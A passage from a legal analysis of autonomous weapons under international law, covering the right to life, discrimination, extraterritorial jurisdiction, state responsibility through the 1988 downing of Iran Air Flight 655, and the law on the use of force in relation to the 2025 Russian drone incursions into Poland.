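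The argument also works better in war, where states most dispute whether human rights law applies, than in policing, where nobody disputes that it does. A soldier may lawfully kill many people he has no need to kill, so he has many chances to show mercy. A police officer may kill only when nothing else will protect life. If the man in the station really is about to stab a child and nothing else can stop him, an officer who decides on a whim not to shoot has failed the child, whom the state has a duty to protect. Choice still matters to some extent, since an officer may accept extra danger to spare the suspect. But the law on policing already requires much of the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

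Shany and Shereshevsky accept two limits to their argument. A dramatic reduction in death and suffering from autonomous weapons might outweigh the loss of choice, and a weapon that could imitate human restraint would weaken the part of their case that rests on what IHL permits. They cite Eric Talbot Jensen, Marco Sassòli, and Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who think autonomous systems may come to follow the laws of war at least as well as people do. For these sceptics, a right to life is a difficult basis for a duty to keep a person in control even when more people die as a result. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that only a very large benefit would justify giving up human control.

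Article 6 probably does not yet contain a separate duty of human control that would apply even to a perfect machine. It does require a judgement about each person at the time force is used, and the state must show that whoever or whatever makes that judgement is capable of making it. In policing, a state could at present show this only for a human.

### Discrimination, investigation and remedy

The right to life also forbids discrimination, and the Committee considers any killing based on discrimination, in law or in fact, to be arbitrary. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one misclassified darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time and the other two more than 34%. A weapon with similar weaknesses would wrongly attack some groups far more often than others.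 The tests are from 2018, and telling men from women is a different task from recognising a threat, so the figures only illustrate the risk.

Human control only partly solves this problem. An officer who reviews one alert at a time may spot an individual mistake, such as a phone that the software took for a gun, but cannot see a pattern, such as the software flagging Black men twice as often as white men. An auditor who reviews a month of alerts can find that pattern. Police who approve shots also have prejudices of their own. The duty not to discriminate is therefore a stronger basis for requiring testing and monitoring than for requiring a person to approve each shot.

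States must also investigate killings by their agents and give the victims' families a remedy. The European Court confirmed in *McCann* that the right to life implies a duty to investigate effectively. Autonomous systems could make investigations easier because robots record video and sensor data, whereas investigators of police shootings often have to depend on officers' memories. But the recordings would not show why the software treated someone as a threat. If the system's engineers cannot explain that either, investigators may be unable to determine whether the shooting resulted from a foreseeable error, a fault in the training data or a defect that will recur.

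Human Rights Watch, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, expects autonomous weapons to leave a gap in criminal accountability. The gap is narrower in human rights law because human rights courts judge states, so a victim's family can win compensation without proving that any particular officer was guilty. Judges can also draw conclusions against a government that holds all the evidence but gives no convincing explanation. The family could still lose the prosecution that the state owes them if the killing was a crime. Requiring a named person to authorise force would help make prosecution possible, if that person had enough information to be fairly blamed.

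### When human rights duties follow a state abroad

A state clearly has human rights obligations to passengers in its own railway stations. Outside its borders, it has these obligations only to people within its "jurisdiction", here meaning people over whom it has a certain kind of power. If a victim was outside the state's jurisdiction, judges do not decide whether the killing was arbitrary.

The European Court interpreted jurisdiction narrowly in *Banković v Belgium* (2001), a case about NATO's 1999 bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, which killed 16 people. The Court held that dropping a bomb on people does not in itself bring them within the jurisdiction of the states that drop it, and declared the case inadmissible.

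The European Court of Human Rights has since recognised two main ways in which a state's jurisdiction extends abroad. One is effective control over territory, as in an occupation. The test is whether the state runs an area through its own forces or a dependent local administration, regardless of how closely an operator controls a weapon. The other is authority and control over a person, such as someone its soldiers have arrested. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), the Court applied this second basis to six Iraqis who had died in Basra in 2003, most of them during British security operations. Britain had taken on powers that a government normally exercises there, including responsibility for security, so its soldiers had authority over the people they killed. The Court found that Britain had violated the duty to investigate five of the deaths.

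*Hanan v Germany* (2021) concerned only the duty to investigate. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on two fuel tankers stolen by the Taliban. The strike killed dozens of people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. The Court held that Germany owed him an effective investigation, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers there and it was already obliged to investigate. The Court found that Germany had carried out an effective investigation, and did not decide whether the airstrike itself had brought the boys within German jurisdiction. Also in 2021, in *Georgia v Russia (II)*, the Court held that Russia had not had jurisdiction over people during the five days of active fighting in 2008, because of the chaos of battle.

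The Grand Chamber took a different view of large-scale war in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia* on 9 July 2025. Russia had planned attacks across Ukraine over years to take control of territory and people, which the judges thought the opposite of chaos. They held that Russia had thereby assumed a degree of responsibility for the people its attacks affected. They also held it responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014 over territory held by separatists under Russian control, killing all 298 people aboard. The missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and nobody had taken adequate steps to verify the target.

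How these rules would apply to an autonomous weapon depends more on where and why a state uses it than on how it works. An autonomous gun at a checkpoint in an occupied town is in territory that the occupying state controls, so the people it shoots are within that state's jurisdiction. The two civilians whom the border battery killed in their light aircraft were also within the jurisdiction of the state that owned the battery, because they had strayed into its airspace. If the battery had fired across the border at the same aircraft, the *Banković* judgment would probably block a claim, unless the shot was part of a campaign like Russia's.

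Using a drone to hunt a particular person abroad by face recognition is closer to *Carter v Russia* (2021). In that case, the Court held that the men who poisoned the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London had exercised power over his life by targeting him at close quarters. A drone's victim could argue that software which follows a chosen face is at least as close a form of targeting. A government would answer that the Court meant the physical presence of its agents. The comparison is weaker if the drone picks a stranger because he fits a general profile.

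The UN Human Rights Committee uses a broader test for the Covenant. In paragraph 63 of General Comment 36, it includes people abroad whose right to life is affected by a state's military or other activities "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) shows that this test was controversial. Norway and France objected that the Committee was going further than the European Court. Germany worried about treating an effect on someone as a basis for jurisdiction, particularly in rescues at sea. The United States rejected any application of the Covenant abroad, because it reads the treaty as protecting only people who are both in a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. Shany proposed a simpler phrase about people over whom a state has power. Heyns and another member, Andreas Zimmermann, insisted on power over a person's enjoyment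 of the right to life, because a state can kill someone without controlling them in any other way, and the Committee kept their wording.

A state should not usually be able to escape the Committee's test by arguing that it could not have foreseen whom an autonomous weapon would select. If it sends a weapon to attack people in a street, it can foresee that the weapon will kill someone there, even if it doesn't know whom. The argument is stronger if a drone malfunctions and attacks a village in a third country. But a state that deploys a weapon without knowing how it will behave has already ignored paragraph 65, and it would be odd if that ignorance freed it from its obligations.

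There may already be a real case. A Russian drone that apparently flew to a set area and chose its own target there, probably propane tanks, killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, according to IrtaFax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*, which relays an August 2026 New York Times investigation. Specialists who examined the wreckage found a small computer for recognising objects and none of the usual equipment for contact with an operator. Reuters could not independently verify the reports of such drones. The European Court cannot hear a case about this attack because Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention in September 2022. Russia is still bound by the Covenant, and the deaths seem to fit the Committee's test, because a strike on propane tanks at a petrol station foreseeably kills whoever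 is there. Russia also claims Zaporizhzhia as its own territory, so it would be awkward for it to argue that the victims were outside its jurisdiction.

### The UN human rights bodies and the Council of Europe

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, can discuss policing, border control and war together, which the CCW's experts cannot. It has dealt with autonomous weapons since Heyns's 2013 report. In October 2022 it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technologies and report in 2025. The Council can order studies and adopt recommendations, but it cannot impose a human-control requirement on states.

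Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Council on 15 June 2026 that states "must update legal frameworks to require human control", according to The Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’*. His call suggests that existing frameworks do not clearly require it. In November, as the CCW's Review Conference was about to start, he called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that people cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control. He also opposed autonomous weapons in policing, even less-lethal ones, because he thinks a machine cannot judge if force is needed or if something milder would do, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). His position on policing goes further than that of the Committee, which has ruled out only lethal autonomous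 weapons outright, and only at protests.

Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes a further legal argument from Türk, that to protect life, states must reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to people who have no authority to use them. He thinks banning weapons that target people would be the most effective way to do this. His argument relies on due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats, which General Comment 36 applies to weapons in unauthorised hands. The duty supports strict controls on who can get autonomous weapons, but a state could comply with it and still keep some for its own police.

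Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the General Assembly to the CCW partly because states there can give more attention to human rights. It also notes that at least two dozen states outside the CCW attended the Assembly's meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Its proposed treaty would require meaningful human control over any "use of force", a phrase it chose to cover police as well as armies.

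The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It covers the use of AI by public authorities, so it would apply to the police robot in the railway station. The parties must assess the risks that such systems pose to human rights and consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", as does the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. A government could therefore avoid the convention by having soldiers rather than police run its border guns. It could not avoid the European Court this way, since the Court has repeatedly judged killings by soldiers, including those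 in Gibraltar and Basra.

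## Iran Air Flight 655 and state responsibility for a weapon's mistake

When a state's armed forces kill foreigners by mistake, the victims' government can bring its own claim under the law of state responsibility, even if no human rights court can hear the victims' families. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. But the captain himself decided to fire, so the case is also relevant to how well a human decision protects against mistakes.

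### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the next seven minutes in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

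The radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside its airway and transmitting a civilian identification code, but a sailor who queried its transponder got a military code in reply. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and the range setting of his query did not move with it. So for almost 90 seconds he was still querying the area around the airfield, where a parked military aircraft probably answered. He announced a possible F-14 fighter, and another sailor put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, William Rogers.

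A petty officer then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking his own console. The large screen could not show altitude. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

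Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. The airliner was then about ten nautical miles away, at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. It descended through that altitude 33 seconds after a missile had hit it.

Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty found no negligence. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. The general in charge of US forces in the region censured the air-defence adviser in a letter, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

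Aegis had not concluded that the aircraft was civilian, so this was not a clear case of the machine being right and the people wrong, though opponents of a human-control requirement could cite it as one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the report that the system could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Commander David Carlson on the frigate USS Sides judged the same contact to be an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and didn't pass on his assessment.

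The software may also have misled the crew. Cox writes that Rogers asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474, after the computer had given it a new number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The answer he received was accurate, but it described the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between the ships, but his timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds when that track was 110 nautical miles away. If Cox is right, the error came partly from the system's design, and not only from the crew misreading accurate data.

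### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. According to the Court's summary, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran relied on the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation and the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against aviation. It also challenged a decision about the incident by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In its main pleading, *Memorial* (1990), Iran added a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries and the UN Charter's ban on force. It argued that the United States could not dismiss the shooting as an accident, and pointed out that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace, that the cruiser had entered Iran's territorial sea, and that the ship had the airline schedule on board.

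The United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. The judges never ruled on the objection, because the two governments began negotiating in 1994, shortly before the hearing. On 22 February 1996 the governments told the Court that they had settled, and its president removed the case from the list the same day (*Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, 1996).

Under the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each. Iran had counted 254 Iranians among the dead, along with 36 people from five other countries. The other $70 million settled separate disputes, and the total included money formerly held in accounts at a Philadelphia bank, according to the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996).

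In the agreement the United States called the incident a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret". It did not admit breaking any rule, and both sides agreed that the settlement would not set a legal precedent. The United States had already apologised and promised to compensate the families in August 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Governments sometimes pay compensation without accepting a legal duty to, so the payment is only weak evidence that the United States thought it was legally responsible.

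### Who answers for the shot

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but states and courts widely treat them as customary law. Under Article 2, Iran would have had to show that the shootdown was attributable to the United States and that it breached an international obligation.

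The downing of Flight 655 is easy to attribute to the United States. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including a navy, is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's rank or function. Under Article 7, this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Cox reports that the Vincennes violated standing orders when it entered Iranian waters, but that violation would not have relieved the United States of responsibility.

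The result is the same whether a person or a computer picked the target, because the state's conduct consists of sending the ship, switching the system on, choosing its mode and leaving it in that mode. Lawyers do not have to decide whether the weapon itself is an organ of the state, any more than they do for a landmine.

Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the main difficulty arises when an operator lacks sufficient control over the conduct in question. She suggests that Article 4 can still cover a weapon that people supervise. It should also cover an unsupervised weapon, because members of the armed forces decided to activate it and rely on it. A state is responsible for a sailor who disobeys orders, so it would be odd if it were not responsible for a drone that leaves its programmed area.

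Under Article 5, a state is responsible for the acts of people or private companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. This could include a contractor that operates an air-defence battery for the government. A firm that only writes target-recognition software probably has no such authority, so its programming errors are not acts of the state, although the government's decisions to buy the software, accept the test results and use it in a weapon are.

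Article 8 covers private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which Nicaraguan rebels had violated the law. The commentary in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report* explains that the court held the United States responsible for its own support for the rebels, but responsible for the rebels' acts only where it had taken part or given directions. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later thought overall control of an organised group was enough, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007. In this test, "effective control" means control over the group's operation, not over territory as in human rights law.

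An autonomous weapon could make that test easier to satisfy. If officials load a target profile and search area into a militia's drones before each attack, they decide more about the attack than advisers who only train the fighters. If they only deliver the drones, Article 8 probably does not apply, and the claim would depend on the rules on assistance.

### Whether an honest mistake breaks a rule

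Fogarty's finding that nobody was negligent helped the Navy decide whether to discipline its sailors, but it did not settle whether the United States had broken international law. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility include no general requirement that a state must have intended harm or been careless. Whether fault matters depends on the primary rule the state allegedly broke, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) also explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A state that promises not to do something at all breaks that promise even if it does the thing by mistake.

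Some of the rules in Iran's case may have been of this kind. Under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, states must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". ICAO's members adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. But it was not yet in force in July 1988 (Papp, 2016), and a state can only breach an obligation that binds it at the time, so Iran would have had to show that the same rule already existed in customary law. The Court would then have had to decide whether the article forbids any shot that hits a civil aircraft, or only a shot at an aircraft that the state knows to be civil.

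IHL contains both kinds of requirement. Attackers must not direct attacks at civilians, and they must do everything feasible to verify their targets. Rogers thought he was firing at a fighter, so Iran's better argument would have been that his crew failed to verify the target. A console a few feet from the officer who advised him showed the correct altitude. The United States could reply that the crew had only minutes and were under fire from gunboats. It could also claim self-defence, which raises the separate question of whether a mistaken belief in an attack can justify force.

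These rules are harder to apply to a malfunction. Suppose a navy has tested its missile thoroughly and uses it correctly, but a defect that no reasonable inspection could have found sends it into an airliner. If the applicable rules require only reasonable care, the state may have broken none of them. The passengers' families may then have no claim under these rules, although there is no doubt which state fired. The same would be true if a sailor had chosen the target. Bo and colleagues see a similar problem with autonomous weapons, because the law has not settled when unintended harm is a breach.

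The state might also plead force majeure. Under Article 23, it must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct helped bring about the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that knowingly deploys a weapon whose behavior it cannot predict has a very weak claim, because it accepted that risk. The claim would be stronger if an unexpected lightning strike set off a properly protected launcher. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must pay for the material loss.

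### What a responsible state owes

If Iran had won, the United States would have had to stop any continuing violation and make full reparation. Reparation can include compensation, restoring what the victim has lost, and giving satisfaction, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. In the 1996 settlement, the United States paid money and expressed regret but did not acknowledge a breach. Iran had also wanted the Court to order the United States to refrain from such violations.

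Fogarty thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a gunfight. Crowe also called the aircraft's failure to monitor the international distress frequency negligent. Under Article 39 a court would consider whether the injured state's negligence contributed to the damage. That could reduce the compensation but would not make the shot lawful. The argument about the pilot was fairly weak. Fogarty himself noted that a pilot climbing out of Bandar Abbas was busy talking to air traffic controllers, and according to Cox, the Vincennes sent none of its ten warnings on the controllers' frequencies.

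States can also agree to pay for harm that nobody caused wrongfully. The International Law Commission treats such a promise as a separate primary obligation, so a state is responsible under the articles only if it fails to pay. A 1972 convention makes launching states absolutely liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would compensate the families in the malfunction case without argument about who had been careless. It would probably have to exclude damage to lawful targets in war.

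### Where the responsibility gap lies

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly be blamed for behaviour that nobody could predict or control. This is a serious problem for criminal law, but a state can be responsible without a guilty individual, both in general international law and in human rights courts. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective, and so suited to duties that many people carry out at different stages. Boutin adds that it does not require any damage and can arise before anyone uses the weapon, for example if a government develops or buys a system that cannot comply with IHL.

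A claim can still be hard to prove when the state that fired holds most of the evidence. Soon after the shooting, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty found it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor. In its memorial, Iran complained that the published report contained hundreds of deletions and that ICAO had relied on much of it without being able to corroborate it. Cox confirms that the Navy initially withheld the fact that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. But Fogarty had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which Iran was best placed to provide.

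Fogarty could contradict the crew only because the ship had recorded its data. The United States controlled that data, just as a state that used an autonomous weapon would control its logs.

Iran has since been the accused state in a similar dispute. On 8 January 2020 its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in a *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), and this time Iran held the evidence about the launcher and its crew.

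Judges can make some allowance when a state cannot get direct proof. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain could not prove who had laid the mines that struck two of its warships in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence, because a state often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. But in the same case Britain refused to hand over secret naval orders, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A government that kept an autonomous weapon's logs secret could cite that precedent.

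Joint operations can make it harder to show which state broke a rule. Rogers told the regional commander that he intended to fire, and the commander concurred, though he had no usable live data link to check the contact. Suppose the commander and the two ships had belonged to three different allies, with one ally's radar supplying the track, another's software labeling it hostile, and the third firing. Attribution would still be easy, since each state answers for its own personnel, but each government could argue that it did its part properly and that the breach happened elsewhere in the network. Under Article 47, Iran could claim against each state responsible for the same wrongful act, without recovering more than its total loss, but it would first have to show which of them had broken a rule. The International Court of Justice also declines to decide a case if it would first have to rule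 on the responsibility of a state that is not before it.

### The same flight with an autonomous system

Suppose instead that the Vincennes's system selects and attacks aircraft by itself. It does not make the crew's mistakes, because it uses the radar data directly instead of relying on their false reports. The airliner's survival depends on the target profile. If the Navy has programmed it to spare any aircraft that is climbing in a civil airway and sending a civilian code, the system does not attack Flight 655.

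A navy at war might be reluctant to do that. Fogarty considered civilian codes unreliable because military aircraft can send them too, and Crowe thought that an attacker might prefer to hide in an airway. Fogarty even wanted to warn Iran that US forces would presume aircraft over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet, but his superior rejected the idea. A system programmed with that rule, and with an instruction to fire at any other aircraft that came within ten miles without answering, would shoot down Flight 655 even with accurate data and no malfunction.

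Under existing law, the United States would clearly be responsible for anything the system did that broke a rule. Iran would still have to show a breach, for example that the commanders failed to take feasible precautions when they chose this profile for use beside a busy airway. That argument would be strong because, according to Iran's memorial, commercial aircraft had made 66 flights along the route in the month before the shooting. But Iran would probably learn how the Americans had configured the system only after the crash.

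Suppose a treaty also required that a person with adequate information be able to judge each attack and stop it. Like the owner of the border battery, the United States would break this rule as soon as the ship operated in automatic mode without such a person. The breach could occur even earlier, in the design, the testing or the way the captain organised his crew, if these made adequate control impossible. Fogarty's recommendations show what might count as a failure of control. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen, find a way to make the transponder query follow its target, strengthen the post of air-warfare coordinator and add simulated airliners to missile exercises.

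One way a treaty could state the duty is as due diligence, which would require the state to take reasonable steps to keep people in control. The United States could then cite Fogarty's findings that the ship's training was adequate and its equipment sound. Iran could answer that reasonable care demands more when the danger is greater, and that the Navy had never before sent one of its newest Aegis cruisers into the Gulf, where airlines operated more than 1,000 flights a week. Judges would have to decide what a careful navy would have done, while the United States held most of the evidence.

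A duty of result would be easier to apply, because a state would breach it whenever the required control was missing, however careful the state had been. But a rule requiring only that a person authorise every shot would not have prevented the 290 deaths in 1988, because the United States would have complied with it. The rule would have to cover what the person knows, for example by forbidding an attack until someone has checked the aircraft's altitude and course against the system's data. Armed forces would resist this, since a crew may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds. Drafters could set a strict duty of result for aircraft near civil airways and a duty of due diligence elsewhere.

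They would also need to avoid phrasing the duty as one to prevent unlawful attacks. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so the breach would again depend on the airliner's destruction. A duty to maintain control would avoid this.

Placing the breach earlier can make compensation harder to get, because a state must pay only for the injury that its breach caused. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty. A state whose unsupervised weapon destroyed an airliner could likewise argue that a human crew might also have fired, and cite the Vincennes as evidence.

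Negotiators could answer this argument by shifting the burden of proof, so that a state that failed to keep control would have to show that adequate control would not have saved the victims. The Court took a similar approach in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to compensate the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had to prove that its own failures had not caused the injuries in Ituri, a district it had occupied.

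## Drones over Poland in 2025 and the law on the use of force

When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, governments could not agree on whether anyone had meant to send them there. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, meant to destroy the aircraft he fired at, although he was wrong about what it was. Intent may affect whether a state has broken the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and whether the victim state may use force in self-defence.

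### The night of 9 September

The drones crossed the border from late on 9 September until the next morning, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, counted 19 breaches. According to Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, Prime Minister Donald Tusk spoke of 21 drones, most of them from Belarus, and Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Prosecutors later put the total above 30. They described the drones they recovered as unarmed decoys, which attackers use to draw fire away from armed drones. A stray missile from a Polish F-16 wrecked the roof of a house.

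Nobody has shown that any of these drones was an AI weapon. A decoy without explosives cannot attack anything, and no published finding suggests that onboard software chose where they flew. On the Polish side, a human, the armed forces' operational commander, decided to shoot down the drones that could pose a threat, according to MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (2025).

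The dispute was about intent. Russia's defence ministry called the incursion an accident, according to The Cipher Brief's *Officials Consider Response as Russian Drones Cross a Line in Poland*, and Belarus blamed jamming. Sikorski said that the Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted". President Trump thought it could have been a mistake. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Allen Weiner on U.S. and Russian Military Actions* (2025), the international lawyer Allen Weiner said he could not know for sure whether the incursion was intentional.

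A NATO source told Reuters that the alliance considered the incursion deliberate but was not treating it as an attack, according to *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for consultations, rather than Article 5, which commits members to help an ally under armed attack. NATO then sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members.

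Such incidents have become more common. The researcher Frederic Lemieux attributed six violations of NATO airspace to Russia in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 in 2026 up to 20 November, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila* (2026). On 29 May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. Romania's president identified it as Russian and thought Ukrainian air defences had probably knocked it off course, while Vladimir Putin suggested it might be Ukrainian. Russian jamming has also diverted Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. NATO jets shot down one over Estonia in May and two over Latvia by mid-August, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026).

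On 20 November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles came down in eastern Poland without hurting anyone. Tusk called it a provocation, according to Ion's *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* (2026). The pilot of a Swedish fighter had permission to shoot down one missile but held fire because he could not confirm the target in bad weather, according to a Kyiv Post report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). A few nights later Polish commanders had authority to destroy a Russian reconnaissance drone, but it turned east and they let it go because shooting it down could have endangered people below.

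### Force, armed attack and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security.

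In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. It distinguished these from mere frontier incidents by their scale and effects. European Pravda's *What is the goal of Russia's mass drone attack on Poland* (2025) applies the Court's phrase to the drone incursion into Poland. The United States has long rejected the Court's threshold and maintains that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

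A state that suffers a use of force short of an armed attack can claim reparation. It can also take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the other state, but these must be peaceful. It can reply with force only to an armed attack, and the reply must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if peaceful means, such as a protest or a negotiation, would not stop the attack. It is proportionate if it does not go beyond what stopping the attack requires. Proportionality in IHL, which concerns harm to civilians, is a separate test.

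Lawyers disagree about how to classify the drones over Poland. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that an act is a use of force only if it has harmful effects, so flying a military aircraft into another state's airspace is not force in itself, though it may be an unlawful threat. He notes that in 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn the flight of an American U-2 spy plane as aggression. Völkerrechtsblog's *Testing NATO's Resolve* treats armed drones on foreign territory as at least a threat of force, and unarmed ones as only a breach of sovereignty. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* calls the Polish response self-defence, because Poland could not know whether the drones were armed until they hit something.

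Poland probably did not need to invoke self-defence under Article 51 to shoot down the drones. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) points out about Galați that a drone entering without permission violates sovereignty even if it got lost. A state may enforce its sovereignty within its territory, and destroying an unmanned military drone there kills no one on the other side. Poland would have needed Article 51 if it had fired at a launch site in Belarus or Russia.

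### Whether the state has to mean it

The Court considered intent most directly in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States claimed self-defence for destroying Iranian platforms in the Gulf after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in 1987 and a mine damaged an American warship in 1988. As Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* recounts, the judges reasoned that the missile, allegedly fired from over 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at the tanker and was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". They also found no proof that Iran had laid a mine that hit another tanker "with the specific intention of harming that ship".

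The judges' description of the missile would fit many autonomous weapons, because an operator sets an area and a target profile and the software picks the object later. If the legal test is whether the weapon was aimed at a particular ship, the state that launched it could always answer that it was not. A court could avoid this by looking at the target profile, since a weapon whose profile matches only one navy's frigates is plainly aimed at that navy.

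The *Nicaragua* judgment also gives some weight to intent. The Court said it was difficult to decide whether Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks because it had little information about their circumstances or possible motives. But it did not say that a state must always have intended an armed attack, and some scholars think *Oil Platforms* was wrong to suggest this.

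Both judgments dealt with self-defence, so they leave open whether Article 2(4) itself requires intent. *Drones Over Europe* finds some support for such a requirement in the article's concern with "international relations" and in the word "against", which suggests that force has an intended object. It also notes that no state had accused Russia of violating Article 2(4) over Galați. That silence is weak evidence, because a government may avoid the accusation just to prevent a wider war. The paper concludes that the law is unclear but that states are wise to be cautious.

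Buchan argues that a use of force does not require intent. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China said the incident violated international law "whether deliberate or not". More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation can help determine whether it is a use of force. Buchan thinks that requiring intent or negligence would let states avoid responsibility when AI behaves unexpectedly, and that having to show that the state caused the harm is enough of a limit. His evidence is not decisive, because China did not mention Article 2(4), and a state that considers expected effects may still require some kind of fault.

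### A weapon that strays and kills

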